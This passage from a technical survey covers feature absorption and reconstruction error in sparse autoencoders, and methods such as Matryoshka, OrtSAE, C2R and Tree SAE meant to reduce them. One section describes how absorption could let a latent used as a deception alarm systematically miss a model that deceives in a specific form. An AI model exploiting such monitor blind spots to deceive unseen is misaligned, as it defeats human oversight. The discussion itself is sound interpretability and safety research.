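With p10 = 0.2 and p11 = 0.1, the sparsity penalty falls from 0.4 to 0.3 as δ goes from 0 to 1. At δ = 1, the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present, and the child latent supplies both directions. This is possible because the encoder and decoder can differ. The parent latent's encoder row subtracts the child direction, while its decoder column is still the parent direction alone.

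Part of this saving comes from a longer decoder column. The second column has length √(1 + δ²), and, as with shrinkage, an SAE could lower its penalty simply by lengthening its columns. If the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its column, the average becomes

p11(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p10

This still decreases throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1, but only from 0.4 to about 0.341. Absorption keeps about 59 percent of its saving.

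SAEs can learn this solution in training. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a follow-up essay on LessWrong, trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When parent and child were both present, only the child latent fired, with a value of 1.42, close to the √2 needed if the decoder column has length 1.

A penalty on the number of active latents, as in JumpReLU SAEs, also rewards absorption, but only when it is complete. In the numerical example, the average count is 0.4 for every δ below 1 and drops to 0.3 at δ = 1.

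TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty, but they limit how many latents can be active, and absorption lets them represent the same features with one fewer. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE with an average of 2 active latents per input on data with 12 features, including one parent and one child. An average of 2.14 features were present, so an SAE with one latent per feature would exceed the limit. With absorption it needs only 1.9 active latents on average, and the trained SAE did show clear absorption. A slightly higher limit would remove the incentive in this toy example, but probably not in a language model, where reconstruction is never perfect and the SAE can use an extra active latent to reduce the remaining error.

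Shi and colleagues note that the derivation compares only members of one family, under idealised conditions, and does not prove that the best possible SAE absorbs. The toy experiments relax some of these conditions. When the parent feature's strength varied slightly, the child latent could not match the variation, so the parent latent fired weakly to make up the difference. Its activation was 0.20 when both features had strength 1 and zero when the parent feature's strength fell to 0.75. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

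In another experiment, the child feature appeared without its parent 5 percent of the time. When both features were present, the parent latent fired at 0.61 with λ at 0.005 and did not fire with λ at 0.02.

Chanin and colleagues use "absorption" for a general latent that fails to fire on some inputs where its concept is present, but *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a dictionary that keeps a shared parent latent and loses the more specific child latents. Suppose that k children are active at once, each differing from the parent by a component of size α. Using the parent latent alone leaves a squared error of α²k but takes k − 1 fewer active latents, so it gives a lower loss when the penalty per active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1).

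### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

To find such gaps in a language model's SAE, researchers need a feature whose presence they can check on every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a token. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and studied the activations at the word whose first letter the model had to give.

For comparison, they trained a linear probe for each letter. Each probe is a simple classifier that learns, from labelled examples, one direction that separates tokens starting with that letter from other tokens. No SAE matched the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, first-letter latents tended to be right when they fired but missed many cases. With a high L0, they tended to miss fewer cases but fire wrongly more often.

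One SAE on layer 3, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that appears to detect tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (how often it is right when it fires) with recall (the share of S tokens it fires on), is 0.81. Yet it does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can name the word's first letter.

A latent that responds to variants of the word "short" fires there instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

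Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this contribution. They set latents to zero one at a time and measured the model's score for the answer "S" relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they took the S-probe component out of the "short" latent's direction, removing the latent had no significant effect. The latent therefore affected the model's spelling of this word through its S component.

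Chanin and colleagues regard absorption as a measurement error of the SAE, not a fact about how the model spells. The model does represent the S in "short", since a supervised probe detects it there. They think it is fair to expect an SAE latent to match the probe, even though the latent learns without labels, because they tested only latents that already looked like first-letter detectors, and a latent should do what its activations suggest it does.

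### Measuring absorption across SAEs

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the F1 score of a classifier built on them by more than 0.03. This prevents harmless splits, such as uppercase and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
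2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
3. Estimate the effect of removing each latent on those tokens. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
4. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

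Mean absorption rates in the Gemma Scope SAEs reached about 0.35. They were higher in sparser SAEs, as the derivation suggests, and also in wider ones. Width probably matters because a wider dictionary has room for more latents devoted to single words, each of which can absorb a more general feature. Widening an SAE can therefore improve its reconstructions while making its general latents less reliable. The rates varied greatly between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

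Chanin and colleagues expect these rates to be underestimates, because the metric misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The metric also fails after layer 17. By then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it produces its answer, so removing latents at the word has little effect. They also describe a variant that measures each latent's contribution to the probe direction. This variant works in every layer but does not test whether the model uses that contribution.

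Shi and colleagues raise a different concern, that the thresholds are set by hand and nobody has estimated the false positive rate. Chanin and colleagues report that a range of thresholds gives similar results, which is better evidence for comparisons between SAEs than for any particular absorption rate.

*SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, uses a revised absorption metric that also counts partial absorption and absorption by several latents, because manual inspection had found cases the original metric missed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audits the suite but leaves out the absorption metric because it diagnoses one specific failure, so the audit does not estimate the metric's noise.

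Spelling may also be an unusual case. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption wherever a common feature accompanies rarer ones, as "noun" accompanies "dog", but their language-model experiments tested only first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts in GPT-2.

### Why missed cases matter for safety monitoring

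Suppose researchers find a latent that seems to fire when a model is being deceptive, and use it as an alarm. They would typically have identified it by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. Those inputs can reveal false alarms, but not the deceptive inputs on which the latent fails to fire. Researchers can find such gaps in a latent for a token's first letter by checking it against a list of all tokens, but nobody has a comparable list for deception.

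The gaps are also systematic. An alarm that independently missed a random 5 percent of deceptive tokens would almost certainly catch a response containing ten of them. With absorption, it could miss all ten if the deception took a form that had its own specific latent, and watching the model for longer would not help if it kept deceiving in the same way.

Adding the absorbing latents to the alarm would close the gaps, but researchers would first have to find them. That would be easiest with labelled examples of the missed cases. With enough of those, researchers could instead train a linear probe, which outperformed the latents at identifying first letters. Absorption also makes it harder to trace how a model performs a task. For example, a diagram of how it spells would need a separate node for every word-specific latent that carries letter information.

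### In what sense absorption is fundamental

In the abstract of a 2024 workshop version of their paper, Chanin and colleagues called absorption "a more fundamental problem" than a poor choice of size or sparsity, and attributed it to the pressure for sparse codes when features occur together. Their evidence supports calling absorption fundamental in that limited sense, and the BatchTopK experiment shows that the pressure does not depend on an L1 penalty.

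It does not support the strongest sense, because the two-latent family contains a counterexample. At δ = 0, the SAE has the same form as at δ = 1, reconstructs every input perfectly, and has one latent for each feature. The standard loss is lower at δ = 1, but another loss could be lower at δ = 0, which is what the Matryoshka loss and several other proposed remedies aim for.

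## Training losses designed to prevent absorption

Since late 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to make absorption increase the overall training loss instead of reducing it. Most of them change the loss or the training data and leave the SAE's standard architecture unchanged.

### How the Matryoshka loss works

The Matryoshka loss, named after Russian nesting dolls, has had the most testing. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of group sizes, the last of which is the full width. Each group starts from the first latent, so every group contains all the smaller ones. Training on an input then has three steps:

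1. The encoder computes all the latents once, as in an ordinary SAE.
2. The decoder builds one reconstruction from the smallest group, adds the further latents of the next group to get a second reconstruction, and continues until it has used every latent.
3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all these reconstructions.

If dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, the reconstruction from the first m latents is

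x̂ₘ = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ

and the loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α·L_aux

where the sum runs over the group sizes and L_aux is the usual auxiliary loss for dead latents, with weight α. With BatchTopK this is the whole loss. A ReLU version adds an L1 penalty.

Suppose that in the earlier example with one parent and one child feature, the smallest group holds only the parent latent and the next group holds both latents. The larger group reconstructs everything perfectly at every degree of absorption δ, so only the smaller one matters. When both features are present, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ, and the smaller group outputs (1 − δ)w1 where the input is w1 + w2. The squared error is 1 for the child direction, which this group has no latent for, plus δ² for the missing part of the parent. Averaged over all inputs, that makes

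p11(1 + δ²)

If the parent latent never fires on child cases, the group's error therefore rises by p11 and the L1 penalty falls by λp11, so full absorption reduces the loss only if λ is greater than 1. With p11 = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, the error would rise by 0.1 and the penalty would fall by 0.04.

A small amount of absorption still lowers the loss under an L1 penalty. Reducing the parent latent by δ on child cases changes the loss by p11(δ² − λδ), which is lowest at δ = λ/2. At λ = 0.4, the parent latent would have the value 0.8 on these cases, the same reduction of λ/2 that the penalty causes in ordinary shrinkage. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but when the parent latent is inactive, another latent can be active in its place. Absorption can still lower the loss if that latent reduces the total error by more than the smaller group's error rises.

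The protection also depends on a group boundary falling between parent and child. If both latents belong to the smallest group, every group reconstructs the input perfectly at every δ, and the incentive for absorption returns. One version of the method draws new group sizes for each batch instead of fixing them. Bussmann and colleagues used fixed sizes in their main experiments because these scored slightly better on Gemma 2 2B.

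The SAE can learn which features are general without labels, because putting them in the smallest group lowers the error. In the example, the smallest group has an error of 0.1 if it contains only the parent latent and 0.3 if it contains only the child latent. A direction between the two gives an even lower error, so narrow groups can end up mixing correlated features.

### Tests of the Matryoshka loss

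Bussmann and colleagues first trained SAEs on synthetic data in which 20 features formed a tree, with each child present only when its parent was. In the standard SAE, parent latents did not fire when a child latent fired. The Matryoshka SAE, with the same encoder and decoder, kept the parent latents active and recovered the true feature directions with only small errors.

A second experiment used a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words still fired on both names.

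The main test was on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, using groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, and compared them with six other kinds of SAE trained on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the results against BatchTopK were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
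| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Absorption fell by about 90 percent, and splitting fell too. Explained variance dropped by two percentage points, which makes the reconstruction error about 7 percent larger. Some loss is hard to avoid, because a general latent that stays active uses a slot that absorption would have freed for another latent. Training also took about 50 percent longer with five groups. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its predictions worsened about as much as with other SAEs at higher L0, despite the larger error.

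They concluded that such defects are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" rather than fundamental limitations. The result supports this conclusion for absorption as measured by the first-letter test, because changing the loss removed most of the defect without changing the form of the SAE.

The original absorption study found that absorption was worse in wider SAEs. *SAEBench* compares seven kinds of SAE at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Averaged over SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200, absorption worsened with width in every kind, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. Undertraining of the wider SAEs could explain some of the general trend, because every SAE was trained on the same number of tokens.

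P-annealing, another change to the loss, consistently gave less absorption than Gated SAEs, although Gated SAEs reconstructed activations better. Choosing SAEs by reconstruction at a given L0, as most researchers had done, would have missed the improvements from both P-annealing and Matryoshka SAEs. Above an L0 of 200, however, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others across the benchmark's tests.

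These two sets of results are not independent, because Bussmann and colleagues took their comparison SAEs from the SAEBench collection and the two projects share authors. A team with a competing method provides better confirmation.

### Penalties on overlapping directions: OrtSAE and C2R

Absorption makes the child latent's decoder direction more similar to the parent's. In the example, the child's direction is w2 + δw1, and its cosine similarity with the parent direction rises from 0 without absorption to 0.71 with full absorption. OrtSAE, which Korznikov and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds the most similar other decoder direction for each latent and adds a penalty that grows with the similarity. To save computation, it searches within random blocks of the dictionary and applies the penalty only on some training steps.

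Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, combine a penalty on overlap with one on activations. C2R stands for cross-sample consistency regularisation. If latent j has the decoder direction most similar to that of latent i, the added loss is the average over i of

ρ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

Here ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that is negative, and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of latent i's squared activations over a batch. Jin and colleagues argue that ordinary sparsity losses are computed separately for each input, so the SAE can represent the same feature with different latents on different inputs. Taking the norm over a whole batch is meant to increase the loss when a feature is divided between latents.

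For example, suppose the parent feature appears alone in 20 of a batch's 100 inputs and with the child feature in another 10, and all decoder directions have length 1. Without absorption, the two norms are √30 and √10, which add up to 8.64. With full absorption, both norms are √20, so their sum rises to 8.94, while the L1 penalty falls from 40 to about 34.

At half absorption, however, the norms add up to only 8.28. By Jin and colleagues' derivation, the sum starts to rise only when δ exceeds

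1/(1 + √(A/B))

where A is the sum of squared parent activations on inputs without the child, and B is the sum of squared child activations. In the example this threshold is 0.41. Features in language models are usually more favourable, because parents are much more common than their children. The median ratio of A to B among the absorption pairs they examined was about 82, which puts the threshold near 0.1, and 88.1 percent of the pairs were above their own thresholds.

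Their theoretical guarantee is therefore conditional, as they acknowledge. In the example, the factor ρ² compensates by rising from 0 to 0.5 as δ increases, so the product of the two factors rises throughout. This suggests that much of C2R's effect comes from the penalty on overlap, which OrtSAE also has.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100. They trained each kind of SAE five times from different random starting points. The table gives averages, with 95 percent confidence intervals for absorption. Fidelity is 1 if replacing activations with reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if the replacement does as much damage as setting the activations to zero.

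| Training method | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.9597 |

This result independently confirms the earlier finding for the Matryoshka loss, using different training text and repeated runs. All three methods clearly reduce absorption. The intervals for OrtSAE and C2R overlap, so it is uncertain which of the two is better.

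Jin and colleagues describe C2R as the best method on absorption, but in their own results Matryoshka had lower absorption rates on Gemma and on Llama 3 8B (0.035, against 0.041 for C2R). C2R had the lowest rate only on Qwen3-8B, where even BatchTopK's rate was only 0.007. A stronger argument for C2R is that it reduces absorption without any loss of fidelity, at least when the added loss has a moderate weight. Doubling that weight cut absorption further, from 0.059 to 0.043, but made reconstructions worse.

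A lower absorption rate can come with a worse dictionary. Jin and colleagues tested a cruder version of C2R that applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours. The absorption rate fell to 0.026, but fidelity dropped to 0.944 and the average similarity between neighbouring decoder directions rose from 0.10 to 0.57.

OrtSAE and C2R both change only the training, and they share a weakness. Under the superposition hypothesis, some true feature directions overlap, so a penalty on decoder overlap can push the latents for those features away from the directions the model uses. Jin and colleagues acknowledge a risk of this kind for C2R. The first-letter test would not necessarily detect such a shift.

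### Masking words during training

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the data and leave the loss as it is. Before a text enters the language model, they give each token a 30 percent chance of being replaced by "...", and they then train the SAE on the resulting activations. This is meant to break up the co-occurrence patterns that favor absorption.

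They added masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents, so their results measure what it contributes on top of that loss. Their absorption score runs the other way from the rates above, with higher values meaning less absorption:

| Model and L0 | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 20 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 160 | 97.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
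| Gemma 2 2B, 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most at the lowest L0 and made absorption slightly worse on Gemma at the two highest L0 values. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. Masking half of the tokens raised the Pythia score at an L0 of 20 to 89.6 but lowered explained variance from 72.2 to 69.5 percent.

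It is also unclear why masking should help with first letters. "Short" starts with S in every context, so replacing the word removes both the feature for "short" and the feature for starting with S. Masking can separate features that merely tend to occur in the same text, but not a feature from one it logically implies. The benefit may come from some other effect of more varied activations. Masking also made simple classifiers built on the latents somewhat more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data.

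### Distilling a core of general latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to find a small set of general latents worth keeping across training runs. They start with a trained Matryoshka SAE and estimate how much each latent in its smallest group affects the language model's next-token loss, by multiplying the latent's activation by the slope of the loss along its decoder direction. They keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90 percent of the total estimated effect, copy their encoder directions into a new SAE, freeze those directions, and train everything else from scratch.

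After seven such cycles on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had survived the last two selections. Martin-Linares and Ling then trained new SAEs of about 65,000 latents around this core. As a check, they tried a core of 197 random directions. Training drove the random core's activity towards zero, while the distilled core remained in use.

The new SAEs had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but automated ratings of interpretability dropped sharply at the lowest L0. In the main version, the core latents do not count towards the BatchTopK limit. This removes the incentive for absorption, because silencing a core latent no longer frees a place for another latent. It also changes how the SAE selects its active latents at inference, so this version changes more than training. Martin-Linares and Ling trained a second version that applies the ordinary limit to every latent and differs from a Matryoshka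 SAE only in its frozen encoder directions. Its results followed similar trends, which suggests that the exemption is not essential. Finding the core takes a lot of compute, but training an SAE around an existing core takes no more than usual.

### Building the hierarchy into the SAE

Tree SAE goes beyond training. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange the latents in layers and assign each latent in a higher layer either to a parent in a lower one or to a root that is always active. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does:

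zᵢ = aᵢ if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise

where aᵢ is the value latent i would have in an ordinary SAE. The training loss adds up reconstruction errors layer by layer, as in the Matryoshka loss. During training, the method periodically moves dead latents to parents whose inputs still have large errors.

The parent rule applies whenever the SAE is in use, so Tree SAE changes both the encoder and the structure of the dictionary. A latent cannot absorb its assigned parent, because silencing the parent would silence the latent too. Latents that the tree does not connect can still absorb one another. For example, a "short" latent assigned to the root could take over cases from a "starts with S" latent.

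Cao and colleagues tested SAEs with about 24,000 latents on GPT-2 small, at L0 values from 32 to 80. Tree SAEs had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka SAEs, and reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. They also had more dead latents, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the rigid tree structure. SAEs that use matching pursuit, another change to the encoder, had more absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs. So changing the encoder does not by itself reduce these problems, and on this test the tree structure reduced them little more than the Matryoshka loss did.

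### One spelling test, mostly on small models

Nearly all of these comparisons rely on the first-letter test, and most use one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most also use a single run per method, though Jin and colleagues used five, and their two 8-billion-parameter models are the largest tested. Absolute rates vary widely between settings. BatchTopK's absorption rate was 0.49 in one study of Gemma, 0.19 in another with a higher L0 and different text, and close to zero on Qwen3-8B. The large reduction under the Matryoshka loss has appeared often enough to be convincing, but differences of a few hundredths between the newer methods are not convincing, particularly given doubts about how reliably SAEBench can rank SAEs.

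First letters may also be an unusually easy case for nested groups. Latents in the smallest groups tend to represent common and strong features, whether or not they are general, because these reduce the total error most. Features such as "starts with S" are very common. A general feature for deception would probably be rare in ordinary text, so its latent could end up in the last group with the latents for particular kinds of deception. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, more than half of the latents first appear in that group, and no group boundary separates them from each other. These tests don't show whether the Matryoshka loss prevents absorption within that group.

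### Whose hierarchy is it?

One objection to nested groups is that they impose a hierarchy instead of finding the language model's own. The experimenter chooses the number and sizes of the groups, and the loss rewards broad latents in the early groups. A set of general and specific latents might reflect that choice more than anything in the model.

The earlier first-letter experiments showed that the model represents the S in "short" and uses it for spelling, so a general latent that fires on that word restores information the model really uses. The standard loss isn't neutral, since it rewards gaps in where general latents fire, and those gaps correspond to nothing in the model. The Matryoshka loss orders the latents but doesn't assign children to parents, and a latent in a late group need not have a parent.

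The reply is weaker when there is no independent test of the general feature. Researchers often treat one latent as another's parent if it fires on nearly all the same inputs. Cao and colleagues show that this can mislead, citing a pair in a Matryoshka SAE that passed this test at 98 percent although the two latents represented unrelated concepts. They propose also requiring both decoder directions to resemble the direction a probe learns for the child concept. Far more pairs from Tree SAEs than from Matryoshka SAEs met this condition, but some of the links built into Tree SAEs also failed it.

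Google DeepMind used a Matryoshka loss to train Gemma Scope 2, its widely used 2025 collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested how stable sets of active latents are in Gemma 3 and other models. They compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same word in "yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. Adding adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the noun's latents. If latents stood for separate properties, most of them should have stayed active.

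The pattern was broadly similar in Matryoshka SAEs and other kinds of SAE, so Bolik and colleagues infer that absorption is not the main cause. Some of the change may accurately reflect the model, because its activation at "shovel" does differ after "yellow". Many of the lost latents had been active at earlier layers, and at the noun most of those were close to their firing thresholds rather than strongly suppressed.

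## What the reconstruction leaves out: dense and curved structure

An SAE can still reconstruct an activation when one latent represents part of what another should. The residual is the part of the activation that all the latents together fail to reconstruct. Some of it is ordinary features that the dictionary has not learned, and more latents or different data can reduce that part. Other structure is hard to represent as a sparse sum of single directions, either because it is dense (present on almost every input) or because it lies along a curve.

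### Errors in directions the model uses

A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 small suggested that SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. The experimenter replaced the activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions and measured how far the model's next-token predictions moved. For comparison, he also replaced them with random points equally far from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Shrinkage did not explain the difference. The accumulation of errors over a text did not explain it either, because a clear gap remained when he altered a single token's activation.

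But random points may be too lenient a comparison. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap disappeared in follow-up work when the random error pointed along the difference between two real activations. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space lies mostly where activations hardly vary, and the model can plausibly ignore errors there. SAE errors seem about as harmful as other errors in directions the model uses.

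What the reconstruction leaves out is still a problem for researchers who trace a model's computation through SAE latents. They usually keep the reconstruction error as an extra, unexplained term. In one such study that Shi and colleagues describe, removing these error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

### How much of the residual is predictable

Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested whether an SAE's error has structure of its own. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and fitted a linear map from the activation x to the SAE's error on it. On held-out activations, the map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A separate linear fit predicted 70 to 95 percent of the variance in the error's squared length. Small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same inputs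 badly.

Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose the dictionary lacks a feature whose direction is the unit vector w, and w is perpendicular to everything else in the activation. The error then contains (w · x)w, which is a linear function of x. Dense components have the same effect. A latent for a component present on almost every input would incur the sparsity penalty almost every time, so the SAE may do better by leaving it out.

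Other errors are not linear in x. For example, a latent that outputs zero when its feature's strength is below 0.3 leaves an error of 0.2 at strength 0.2 and no error at strength 1. Engels and colleagues call the part of the error they could not predict linearly from x "nonlinear error". They suggest that it comes largely from the SAE itself and contains fewer unlearned features than the predictable part.

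They tested this by training new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, against 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on automated ratings of interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction but too small to show that the two parts are different in kind. Both parts harmed the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

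Predicting the residual does not explain it either. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel to the SAE, which would carry the predictable part of the residual outside the sparse code. This would improve reconstruction, but researchers would still have to work out what the channel contains.

### Why a fitted floor is not a proof

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of variance as a function of the width n:

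0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

By this formula, an SAE with 16,384 latents leaves about 31 percent of the variance unexplained, and one with 1,048,576 leaves about 22 percent. Halving the distance to the floor of 18.6 percent takes nearly nine times as many latents. The nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as the width grew, so Engels and colleagues concluded that scaling up SAEs may not be the best way to explain more of the model.

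The floor is extrapolated beyond the widths anyone measured. Gao and colleagues, who had earlier needed a similar constant, showed how such a floor could be illusory. They trained SAEs on random Gaussian data, which has no sparse structure, and the error fell roughly as the width to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 on GPT-2 activations. At the slower rate, widening the dictionary 64-fold cuts the error by only about 15 percent. If activations contain a component without sparse structure, its contribution to the error would look constant over the measured range while still shrinking towards zero.

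The fit also describes only one layer and one kind of SAE at one level of sparsity. The nonlinear part was smaller at higher L0, and in some other layers it fell somewhat with width. The error also can't have a positive lower bound across all widths, since an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything. Still, the curve shows that reducing the error through width alone takes very large increases in width, and that making the residual small in practice requires some other change.

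Engels and colleagues tested a better encoder by keeping the dictionary fixed and using a slower search to choose the active latents on each input. The total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

### Training on the model's outputs

Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not the model uses it. In 2024, Braun and colleagues changed this weighting with end-to-end training, which alters only how the SAE is trained. They pass the SAE's reconstruction through the remaining layers of the language model and train the SAE to make the final predictions match the original ones.

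Shi and colleagues report a result that shows how much the training objective matters. At one site, the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first position in the text. An ordinary SAE used 593 latents for it, while an end-to-end SAE used only two.

The drawback is that every training step requires a forward and backward pass through the later layers. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) compared this with adjusting the language model instead of the SAE. They insert a trained SAE, freeze it, and add a small correction to the weight matrices of the model's layers. A matrix W becomes W + AB, where A and B are thin matrices with few parameters. They train only A and B, to make the model's predictions with the SAE in place match the original model's.

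On the Gemma Scope SAEs, this closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap in prediction loss between the model with and without the SAE, using only 15 million tokens of training. The next table gives the training hours three methods needed to reach a given prediction loss on Gemma 2 2B, whose loss without an SAE is 2.476. All three used TopK SAEs with 18,432 latents and an L0 of 64.

| Prediction loss | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | Ordinary SAE, adapted model |
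|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 59 | 37 | 12 |
| 2.59 | not reached | 79 | 12 |
| 2.57 | not reached | 243 | 12 |
| 2.55 | not reached | not reached | 107 |

On Llama 3.2 1B, adapting the model was again faster, but the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss, 2.67 against 2.70. Adaptation helped most when several SAEs were in use at once. When seven were inserted into Llama 3.1 8B, their compounded errors raised the prediction loss to 7.83, and adaptation reduced it to 2.78.

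Neither method requires the reconstruction to become more faithful. End-to-end training scores only the final predictions, so the SAE can omit or distort parts of the activation in any way that doesn't affect them. Adaptation leaves the dictionary unchanged, including its absorption and unexplained directions. When Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, the residual also stayed the same, and those layers learned to compensate for it. Any explanation researchers then build describes the adapted model, which may reach its answers differently from the original.

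### Training on a narrow domain

Changing the training data is a more direct way to shrink the residual. An SAE trained on general text has to divide its latents among all subjects, and features that are rare in that text may get none. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 questions and answers or roughly 50 million tokens. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and compared the results with Gemma Scope.

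The medical SAEs explained about 15 to 20 percent more of the variance at every L0 that O'Neill and colleagues compared, and the latents matched clinical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The linearly predictable part of the error also shrank, as one would expect if much of it had consisted of unlearned medical features. Some of the gain may come from the format of the data, however. O'Neill and colleagues put all their examples into a uniform format, and most were multiple-choice exam questions, which are easier for an SAE to reconstruct if it has trained on the same layout.

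The remaining error was smaller, but a larger share of it was nonlinear, so the change in data mainly reduced the linear part, which wider dictionaries also reduce. A domain-specific SAE is also of limited use for finding unexpected behavior. Checking whether a medical assistant has started to deceive its users requires latents for deception, which an SAE trained on medical exam questions is unlikely to learn.

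### Features that need more than one direction

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several numbers to describe them, not just a strength along one direction. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts that are either independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could be independent, so the pair would be reducible. Dog breeds are also reducible, because a dog normally has only one breed and so the parts for different breeds would not normally be active together.

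A circle is irreducible because the coordinates of a point at angle θ, (cos θ, sin θ), restrict each other. To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. In Mistral 7B, days and months did too.

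Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can do calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes a certain number of days after another. When the experimenters copied only the circular part of an activation from one problem into another, the answers changed almost as much as when they copied the whole layer. Shi and colleagues point out that this shows the circle carries enough information for the task, but not that the model computes with it. GPT-2 small has clean circles too, but it solved only 8 of 49 problems about days, and nobody tested whether it uses its circles.

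A sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from representing such a circle compactly. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1. Four latents, pointing right, left, up and down, can reconstruct every day exactly, but nearly all the days need two of them, and the activations add up to 1.27 on average. Seven latents that each point at one day also reconstruct every day exactly, but only one is active at a time, with an activation of 1. Both an L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active latents therefore favour the seven latents.

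If the model uses every point on the circle and not just seven, one active latent can only approximate the position. Adding latents makes the approximation more accurate but splits the concept across more of them. The average squared error is about 5 percent of the squared radius with eight evenly spaced latents and about 1.3 percent with sixteen.

### Testing SAEs on curved surfaces

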